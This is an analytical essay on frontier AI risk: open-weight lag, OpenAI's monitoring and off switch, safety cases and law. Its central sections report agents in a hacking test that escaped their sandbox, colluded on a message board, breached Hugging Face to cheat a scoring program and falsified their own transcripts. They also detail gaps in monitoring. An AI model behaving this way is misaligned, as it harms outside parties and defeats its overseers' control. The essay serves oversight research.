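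If the task horizon doubles every four months, a lag of four to seven months lets closed models handle tasks 2 to 3.4 times as long as open models can (2^(4/4) to 2^(7/4)), which is a modest lead. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so with the same lag, criminals would have a comparable open model between January and April 2027. This fits the NCSC's forecast of 2027.

But these dates are not precise enough to plan around. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. However, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than it measured.

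The lag also varies between skills. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 within a day of its launch on a well-known ranking for building the visible parts of websites. AISI says its hacking results support no conclusions about other abilities, so governments cannot use them to estimate how long they have to prepare for an open model that could help make a biological weapon.

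Cost will not hold attackers back for long. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. On tasks that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50.

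### What defenders can do in four to seven months

Software companies can find and repair many flaws in this time, especially if they get access to the best closed models before the public does. But an Anthropic executive told British MPs that Mythos was finding "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Even at 20,000 a month, that is 80,000 flaws in four months and 140,000 in seven. Many may be minor, but people or other AI systems still have to check them, write repairs and make sure the repairs do not break anything.

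Repairs also have to reach the affected systems, as the Commons committee points out. Large technology companies can therefore use the buffer much better than hospitals or small firms, and equipment that nobody maintains will stay vulnerable however long the buffer lasts. For old software, it may be better to eliminate whole classes of weakness. DARPA is funding a project to translate programs from C, an older programming language in which certain memory errors are easy to make, into Rust, which prevents most of them. A project on that scale will take much longer than seven months.

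In biology, one of the best ways to prevent misuse is to screen DNA orders. Laboratories commonly buy custom-made DNA from companies that can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before making anything. Screening works the same way whether the customer got help from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook, so it does not depend on any AI developer's safeguards. A company that already screens could update its list or tighten its customer checks within a few months. Getting every supplier to screen would take far longer, and until then a buyer could look for one that does not, so governments would need to start well before an open-weight model with dangerous biological capabilities appears.

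Bengio and colleagues call such measures societal resilience, meaning society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. A firm can resist ransomware by requiring a second proof of identity at login, absorb an attack by dividing its network so that the malware cannot spread everywhere, and recover from backups kept offline. Reporting the attack helps others adapt. These precautions are older than modern AI and remain useful even if every AI safeguard fails.

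There is little evidence on how well resilience measures work against harms from AI, and weak points in one system can undo good work in another. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from reaching work. Resilience also lacks funding. AISI has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting social systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but only part of that is for resilience. Each company has a reason to leave the expense to others, because everyone benefits from a more resilient society.

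### The dispute over open weights

Open-weight models have advantages. Researchers can examine their internal workings, as AISI's own staff do and as some safety research requires. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt a model to it. AISI also notes that nobody can change or withdraw an open model after people have come to rely on it. This makes open models dependable, but it also makes them dangerous when misused.

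Competition and national independence matter as well. In July 2026, nearly 150 companies signed a letter against new restrictions on open-weight models. The Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* agrees, arguing that reliance on a single supplier would let one government switch off another country's AI overnight. The concern is serious because the US government has already directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

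Both sides have commercial motives. Cheap open models help companies that sell chips or hosting, and put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. OpenAI signed the letter, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models. Anthropic did not sign, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban. These interests are a reason to check each company's claims carefully, but they do not make the claims false.

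The case for limiting the release of open-weight models applies mainly to the most capable ones. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can restrict it the same day. Published weights cannot be recalled, and most of the harm from a mistake falls on people who had no part in the decision to release them. This seems a strong enough reason to delay publishing models that could do serious damage without their safeguards. For weaker models, the benefits of open release probably outweigh the risk, and the same limits would mostly burden universities and small companies.

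Delaying the release of open weights would preserve most of their advantages, because researchers and small countries would still get the model later. It would also give defenders more time, but only until another developer publishes a comparable model, so restraint by one company achieves little if its rivals do not wait. Many of the leading open models now come from China. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping urged an international audience to encourage open source but also warned about AI's advance. The Wire China suggests that Beijing may now need limits of its own.

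National restrictions would be hard to enforce. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a general ban. A ban on a particular model could keep it out of American companies and government offices, but a criminal who already has a copy would ignore it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. Once a model's weights are public, the most useful remaining measures protect the likely victims.

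## Alignment, monitoring and containment before release

Refusal training, filters and account bans mainly protect against customers with bad intentions. They are much less useful when a model takes a harmful action that nobody asked for, which can happen months before it has any customers. Developers have three main protections against this.

Alignment means making a model pursue the goals that its developers and users intend, within the limits they set, so that it does not attempt anything harmful. Monitoring means checking a model's reasoning, internal activity and tool use for signs of trouble, so that misbehaviour does not continue unnoticed. Containment means restricting what a model can reach, usually by running it in a sandbox with few permissions and little or no internet access, to limit damage to other systems if it misbehaves.

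Suppose a model has to complete a spreadsheet but cannot open a file it needs. An aligned model reports the problem and stops. If the model instead tries to get around the network restrictions, containment should block it and monitoring should alert someone to the attempt. A model in training at OpenAI faced almost exactly this task in May 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, the model attacked an internal service to try to reach the internet. That attempt failed, but later ones succeeded.

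### Risks before release

Safety frameworks focus mostly on public release. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. This focus made sense while the main worry was criminal customers, since outsiders cannot normally use an unreleased model. It protects much less against what a model does on its own during training, testing and use inside the company.

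In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and software rewards it for success. Many of these tasks involve tools, so the model can already affect other systems while it is learning which behaviour earns a reward. Capability tests are riskier still, because a model may be making its strongest attempts at hacking while its safeguards are switched off.

Internal deployment exposes more of the company. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that staff can give a model access to the wider internet, workplace chat, code and internal systems. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, the model that had disproved the Erdős conjecture posted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although its instructions limited it to the chat program Slack. Earlier models had stopped when they reached such a limit. OpenAI withdrew the newer model from internal use in July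 2026.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes other dangers. An employee, or outsiders who broke in, could misuse a version without safeguards. A model that writes code for its successors could also quietly sabotage the research, for example by changing a few results. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the July incidents to a new aeroplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

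Governments have started to take an interest in this stage. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks now emerge during development. The institute wants to help establish better practices but does not plan to make them compulsory.

### What the agents did

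The Hugging Face breach began with ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models. An unreleased research model drove most of the later attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

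Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they all used the same internal service to install software, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help there. Other agents found it and replied. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to deceive the program, and one agent assigned much of the work. They got onto the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and broke into the company's systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

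Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained administrator control of a group of computers. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The agents gained nothing in the test, because OpenAI's scoring program did not make the extra check.

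Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called it "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The dates below come from OpenAI's two accounts.

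| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use an earlier message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
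| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the software service, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigated |

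An alert led OpenAI to the first intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems eight days after it happened and about eight weeks after staff first saw an agent on a message board. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because in June the responders found the right test and let it continue.

### What the investigations found

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and traces it partly to training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and weak points, and the training reinforced this behaviour. The agents also rarely gave up. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

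OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI emphasises attempts to cheat by looking up solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had the flags.

METR's investigation is the best outside evidence on the incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, which often made mistakes. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the later attack on its own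 network. Almost all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account for the rest of the incident.

Companies other than OpenAI have also had such incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* links to a report that Anthropic's Claude escaped testing and breached three companies. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, including Google and Meta. Poor security at one company is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

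### OpenAI's new protections

In August, OpenAI began isolating its research systems more strictly and monitoring far more of its models' work. On 18 November, it published a fuller account of its approach, which combines alignment, sandboxes, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. The emphasis changes as a model moves towards release.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
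|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments, with no live internet in frontier training | Containment |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, workplace chat, code and internal systems | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the systems they connect | Protection against both misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

This order makes sense because a model needs access to real systems to be useful at work. That access weakens containment, so the other protections have to be stronger. OpenAI therefore needs good evidence of alignment before it lets its own staff use a model.

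OpenAI's work on a model in training stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI has also built a central off switch for research, called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job gets an identification number, which the computers running the model check before they produce any output. Once a person or monitoring system cancels the number, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests for output fail.

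This design is sensible because it doesn't rely on each research team to write its own off switch. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something orders a stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the August rules, under which OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. If both steps take the full time, the model keeps running for about an hour and the off switch accounts for roughly 1% of the delay, so faster decisions would help much more than a faster switch.

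CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

Diario TI's *OpenAI* describes four stages in the monitoring system. Small classifiers first check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. They flag many harmless cases to avoid missing dangerous ones. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can examine the whole history. For sensitive work, another automated check compares that history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal use of its programming tool, Codex.

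OpenAI does not yet know how well the first stage detects unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers label harmless. If a new kind of misbehaviour always escaped the classifiers and occurred 50 separate times, the chance that at least one case reached the reviewing model would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If it occurred only once, the chance would be 5%. Random checks are therefore likely to find misbehaviour repeated across hundreds of agents, but would usually miss a single serious act that the classifiers missed.

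### Early results

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI thinks this would have left enough time to stop them.

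That is probably true, but the test was easier than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the breach to make its monitoring better at recognising the same types of behaviour. OpenAI ran the test itself, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the result. The replay also could not test how staff would respond, and in June they had decided to let the run continue.

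On 20 September, a research model in training used a network configuration error to gain limited internet access from an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate. OpenAI says its monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

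Containment failed again less than a month after OpenAI described its stricter controls, but monitoring detected the problem within minutes, so staff could investigate while the run was still going. The contrast with July is large, though these figures also come from OpenAI.

In late September, news also emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. The decision was based on the model's behaviour rather than a capability threshold. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the same month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training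 run.

### Why monitoring may get harder

Monitorability, or how reliably unsafe behaviour can be detected from a model's reasoning and actions, was high in July. The agents wrote openly about cheating, stolen access and doubts about whether they had permission, so a monitor could find plenty of evidence in their reasoning.

Later models' reasoning may be harder to read. Reinforcement learning mostly rewards results, so nothing guarantees that the written reasoning will remain complete or honest. A more capable model may also need to write down fewer steps to do the same harm. Claude Opus 4.6 has already shown a gap between what it recognizes and what it writes, since it could usually identify a test but rarely mentioned this unprompted.

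If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may stop cheating, but they could also make the problem worse by teaching it to cheat without mentioning it. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself.

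Records of actions are not fully reliable either. The July agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts because they expected the scoring program to read them. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. All the cases it saw were small, but the agents developed the method within days.

OpenAI found that monitorability decreased in GPT-6 Astra. This is especially worrying now that OpenAI depends more on monitoring, and a successful replay with an older model gives little reassurance about the next one. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an unconfirmed Axios report of worse problems in unreleased models, which unnamed sources said showed signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations. Such claims are hard to assess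 without published tests.

Checks on a model's internal activity and on network records are a partial remedy, because they do not depend on what the model writes. Developers can also avoid training directly against the signals their monitors use. That would keep the monitors useful for longer, but it means tolerating some bad reasoning in the short term.

### Fixable errors or a deeper failure

The UN's scientific panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities (United Nations, 2026). The UN released the report in July 2026, before the breach became public. In a brief that September, the panel went further and described safeguarding as "unravelling".

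Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that critics of such alarming reports typically blame poor programming, bad security or both. Its two writers see little evidence that the agents acted by their own will, although they claim no special knowledge of AI and consider the risks real. Whether an agent has anything like a will makes little difference to the company whose servers it breaks into, but poor security does matter.

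There is good evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the breach with methods it already had. It had not run its reasoning monitors on these tests, it had given many agents the same credentials, and its staff had ignored a clear warning. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT reduced the research model's tendency to compromise systems in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Testers can monitor the model even when they have to switch off other safeguards, because a monitor need not interfere unless the model leaves its task.

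Even a 100-fold reduction has limits when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to start the message board. The agents also exploited flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, so no checklist could have covered them. Christiano thinks that none of the proposed fixes for models that cheat is reliable yet, which is one reason he favours slowing development. He also argues that the attack resembled an attempted AI takeover in most respects, although the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control.

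Between July and September, the time OpenAI took to notice an escape fell from days to minutes, and the company accepted an expensive halt. "Unravelling" is therefore too strong a word for what happened, though it fits containment better, since agents broke out of environments that OpenAI had tested and then out of one it had tried to secure more strictly. The security errors look fixable, but the models' tendency to seek a way around every obstacle came partly from training. OpenAI now rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken. This change is promising, but the company has not shown that it removes the tendency, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the problem was not solved by September.

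OpenAI's improvements also apply only to the models it runs. The company expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Anyone who downloads such a model can run thousands of agents without a monitor or an off switch.

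## Safety cases as a standard of proof

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Without one, a developer can test a model, filter its answers, monitor its work and run it in a sandbox but never explain why these measures make it safe enough.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The claim is the safety goal, which in the paper's example is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The evidence includes test results and expert reviews, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough to support the claim. The setting covers the model, its users, its safeguards and the period for which the argument holds. In the example, the developer needs a new case once better software or further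 training has improved the model by more than a set margin.

The same model can be safe in one company and dangerous in another. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot maker that wants to use a coding agent to program machines that work alongside people. The firm already has a good safety case for human-written code, so the case for the agent only has to cover its mistakes and any scheming (covert pursuit of its own goals). The firm must keep the risk of injury very low and the damage from faulty code below $10 million.

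A test report gives results, and readers must decide whether they are good enough. A system card, which developers often publish with a new model, combines such results with descriptions of the safeguards, but it need not connect them to a claim about the total risk. A checklist records that the developer took the required steps, but the system may still be dangerous. A frontier safety framework is a policy for all of a company's models. A safety case covers one system, and its writers must also justify the framework, for example by explaining why a model below a capability threshold is safe enough to release.

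### Moving the burden of proof

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to 1965, when the British nuclear industry formally introduced them. Companies in other industries, such as petrochemicals and transport, mostly had to follow fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because a company could obey every rule without studying how its whole system might fail. Safety cases later spread to aviation, defence and self-driving cars.

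Buhl and colleagues explain that reviewers of a safety case assume the system is unsafe unless the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. With ordinary testing, a release tends to go ahead unless someone finds a problem. The difference is greatest when the evidence is unclear, because under a safety case uncertainty counts against release. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, could not show whether the risk was low or high.

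OpenAI applied a similar standard in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment" (Help Net Security). Its leaders have since proposed requiring all companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability limit (OpenAI).

### Inability, control and trustworthiness

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the main arguments a developer can make that a model is safe. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A control argument is that the safeguards would stop the model from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would not attempt serious harm even though it could succeed. For much more powerful systems, the developer could also defer to credible AI advisers, but would then need a separate argument for trusting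 them.

The simplest argument is that a model is unable to cause serious harm. It requires no judgement about the model's intentions or the quality of its safeguards, but it stops working as models improve. Both Astra models took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, so OpenAI can no longer argue that they lack serious hacking skills. It might still argue that they cannot help a beginner make a biological virus, but it would need separate evidence for that.

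Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, the safety case depends on control (safeguards would prevent the harm) and trustworthiness (the model wouldn't cause harm even if it could). OpenAI wrote in November that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm." But containment weakens once a model gets access to real systems, so the case then relies most on trustworthiness, which has the least settled evidence, at the point when a mistake could affect the most people.

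Rising capability also weakens the control argument, since a better hacker is harder to contain.

### A small safety case for a coding agent

Suppose an AI company wants its staff to use a new agent to write internal software. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes how such an agent could insert a backdoor (a hidden way past normal controls) and exploit it later.

The company claims that the chance of a deliberate backdoor reaching its live systems within six months is below 1%. The claim covers a single version of the agent, which has no live internet access and writes 50,000 code changes in that time. An automated monitor and a human reviewer check every change.

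| Premise | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to insert a backdoor | No attempts in 30,000 test tasks | At most 1 change in 10,000 |
| The monitor catches nearly all attempts | It caught 990 of 1,000 planted backdoors | Misses 1% |
| Reviewers catch most of the rest | They caught 90 of 100 planted backdoors | Miss 10% |

The expected number of backdoors that get through is

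50,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.005.

That is about a 0.5% chance, half the limit, so the case appears to succeed.

The safety case's weakest premise is that the monitor will catch the agent's backdoors. If people or an older model wrote the 1,000 planted backdoors, the test shows only that the monitor recognises the methods they used. The new agent may be better at hiding code, and it may write down less of its reasoning, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. If the monitor misses 20% of the agent's own backdoors, the chance that one gets through rises to about 10%.

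The human reviewers may not help as much as the table suggests either. Code subtle enough to fool the monitor will often fool a person, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* warns that agents could also influence employees' decisions. If reviewers miss half of what the monitor misses, the chance is about 39%, so two plausible changes are enough to make a safety case that passed easily fail badly.

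The company could get better evidence by telling its strongest model to write backdoors that get past the monitor. OpenAI tests its sandboxes in a similar way, by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

The limit of one attempt in 10,000 follows from a short calculation. If a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

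(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were above this bound, a series with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

With 30,000 clean runs, the bound is one in 10,000. To claim a rate below one in a million, a developer needs about three million clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million runs in total.

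Short automated tests can be run millions of times, but long tasks cannot. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's network cost $168, so three million runs would cost about $500 million. Buhl and colleagues give an example target of one catastrophe in ten million years, which would take 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe to establish by observation alone.

Developers can reduce the number of trials needed by testing each layer of protection separately. If two layers fail independently, and each fails at most once in 1,000 times, together they would fail at most once in a million. Running 3,000 trials of each layer without a failure would support the two individual figures, and would take nearly three million fewer runs than testing the layers together. But those 6,000 trials would not test whether the layers fail independently.

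The bound also holds only for conditions like those of the test. A developer could reach three million runs by repeating 300 tasks 10,000 times each, but would learn little about how the model handles other tasks. New tools, longer assignments or further training can change the failure rate, so the old runs may no longer be valid evidence. With capabilities doubling every few months, collecting the evidence could easily take longer than the model stays in use.

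Evaluation awareness makes even a large, varied test less informative. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 80% of evaluations in AISI's tests. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other 20% of runs provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. Three million clean runs then count as only 600,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in a million to five in a million. Even this bound is optimistic, because the tests a model fails to recognise may not resemble the situations in which it would misbehave.

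Clean test runs can therefore support the claim that a model has no fairly common failures, but they can't show that a catastrophe is as unlikely as people would want. To show that, a developer needs some understanding of why the model behaves as it does, and researchers don't yet have enough.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published its guidelines for documenting the safety of frontier training runs on 28 September 2026. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

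The technical guidelines respond closely to the July breach. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating and test every service a model could reach. They should store transcripts where nobody can alter them, and block a run if the model recognises tests more often than a set limit. The software that grades a model should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful to monitors.

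Other guidelines would have several senior managers review the safety case and let each of them veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers would include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to grade other models, so that they can undo the effects.

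Staff would record their objections before a run begins, and the company would investigate and disclose incidents afterwards. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This is a good suggestion because blocked attempts are direct evidence against the claim that a model will not attempt harm.

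Most of the guidelines describe good practices, so a company that followed them all would still have to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. They also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases into its process.

Recorded objections are useful only if staff feel free to make them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had left colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that raising safety concerns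 had played no part. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but the fear could discourage objections either way.

### Criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In established industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. An aircraft's safety, for example, depends on decisions its engineers made throughout development as well as on how it performed in tests. AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify releasing a finished model.

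This undermines a common argument for AI safety cases, which is that safety cases have worked in aviation and nuclear power. That precedent offers little support if AI developers leave out the methods those industries use. Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments within AI safety cases. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence is sufficient.

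OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism because they apply during training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to making a separate safety case for each stage, since decisions early in training affect the risks of deployment.

Their own example starts from the claim that a model will not lead to a catastrophe. It then links two dangers, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, to controls in development, deployment and later use. The structure is more complete, but they have not tried it on a real release, and they concede that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for AI.

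Under the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", a company must keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The company doesn't have to prove that the probability of harm is tiny. But the principle also gives a developer in a commercial race plenty of room to decide that another month of safety work would be disproportionate.

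### Paperwork and hidden assumptions

A company that wants to release a model can usually find some evidence that it is safe, and a long document may make a weak argument look respectable. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical proof that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast.

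The best argument for safety cases is that they expose assumptions that others can check. A checklist for ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face breach, could truthfully have recorded that the agents ran in a sandbox. A safety case would have had to include the assumption that each agent worked alone and had no internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, responders found agents using a message board in an earlier ExploitGym run. With a safety case, they would have known that this assumption was false and the company no longer had a valid case for continuing.

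They might have let the run continue anyway, as they did. A safety case therefore needs rules that stop the work if a premise turns out to be false, and reviewers who do not depend on the run's success. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this method. That is a reason for caution, but a written opposing argument seems worth trying because AI developers still judge so much of their own work.

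OpenAI has begun to let outsiders check some premises of its safety argument. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a four-month project in which a team of six from Apollo Research will test four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If any of them turns out to be false, OpenAI will have to rewrite part of its argument.

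## What the law requires of developers

OpenAI wrote its guidelines for safety cases voluntarily and could drop them, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Laws can take away that freedom, but most existing ones do so only in part. Developers can face four kinds of legal duty: to publish a safety policy, to follow it, to meet a standard set by the state, and to stop when an official orders it.

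In the invented ransomware example, a duty to publish means the developer must disclose its limit of $5 million a year in added ransomware losses. If the law also requires the developer to follow its policy, the state can fine it for releasing a model that adds $6 million, though the developer may be able to raise its limit to $10 million first. Under a state standard, the government sets the limit. If officials have the power to stop a model, they can withdraw it even if the developer estimates that it adds only $3 million in losses.

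### The main laws side by side

American states mostly require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the lawyer Jonathan Tam, Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. The EU and China also set standards and can stop a model.

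| Law | Scope | Trigger | Kinds of duty | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
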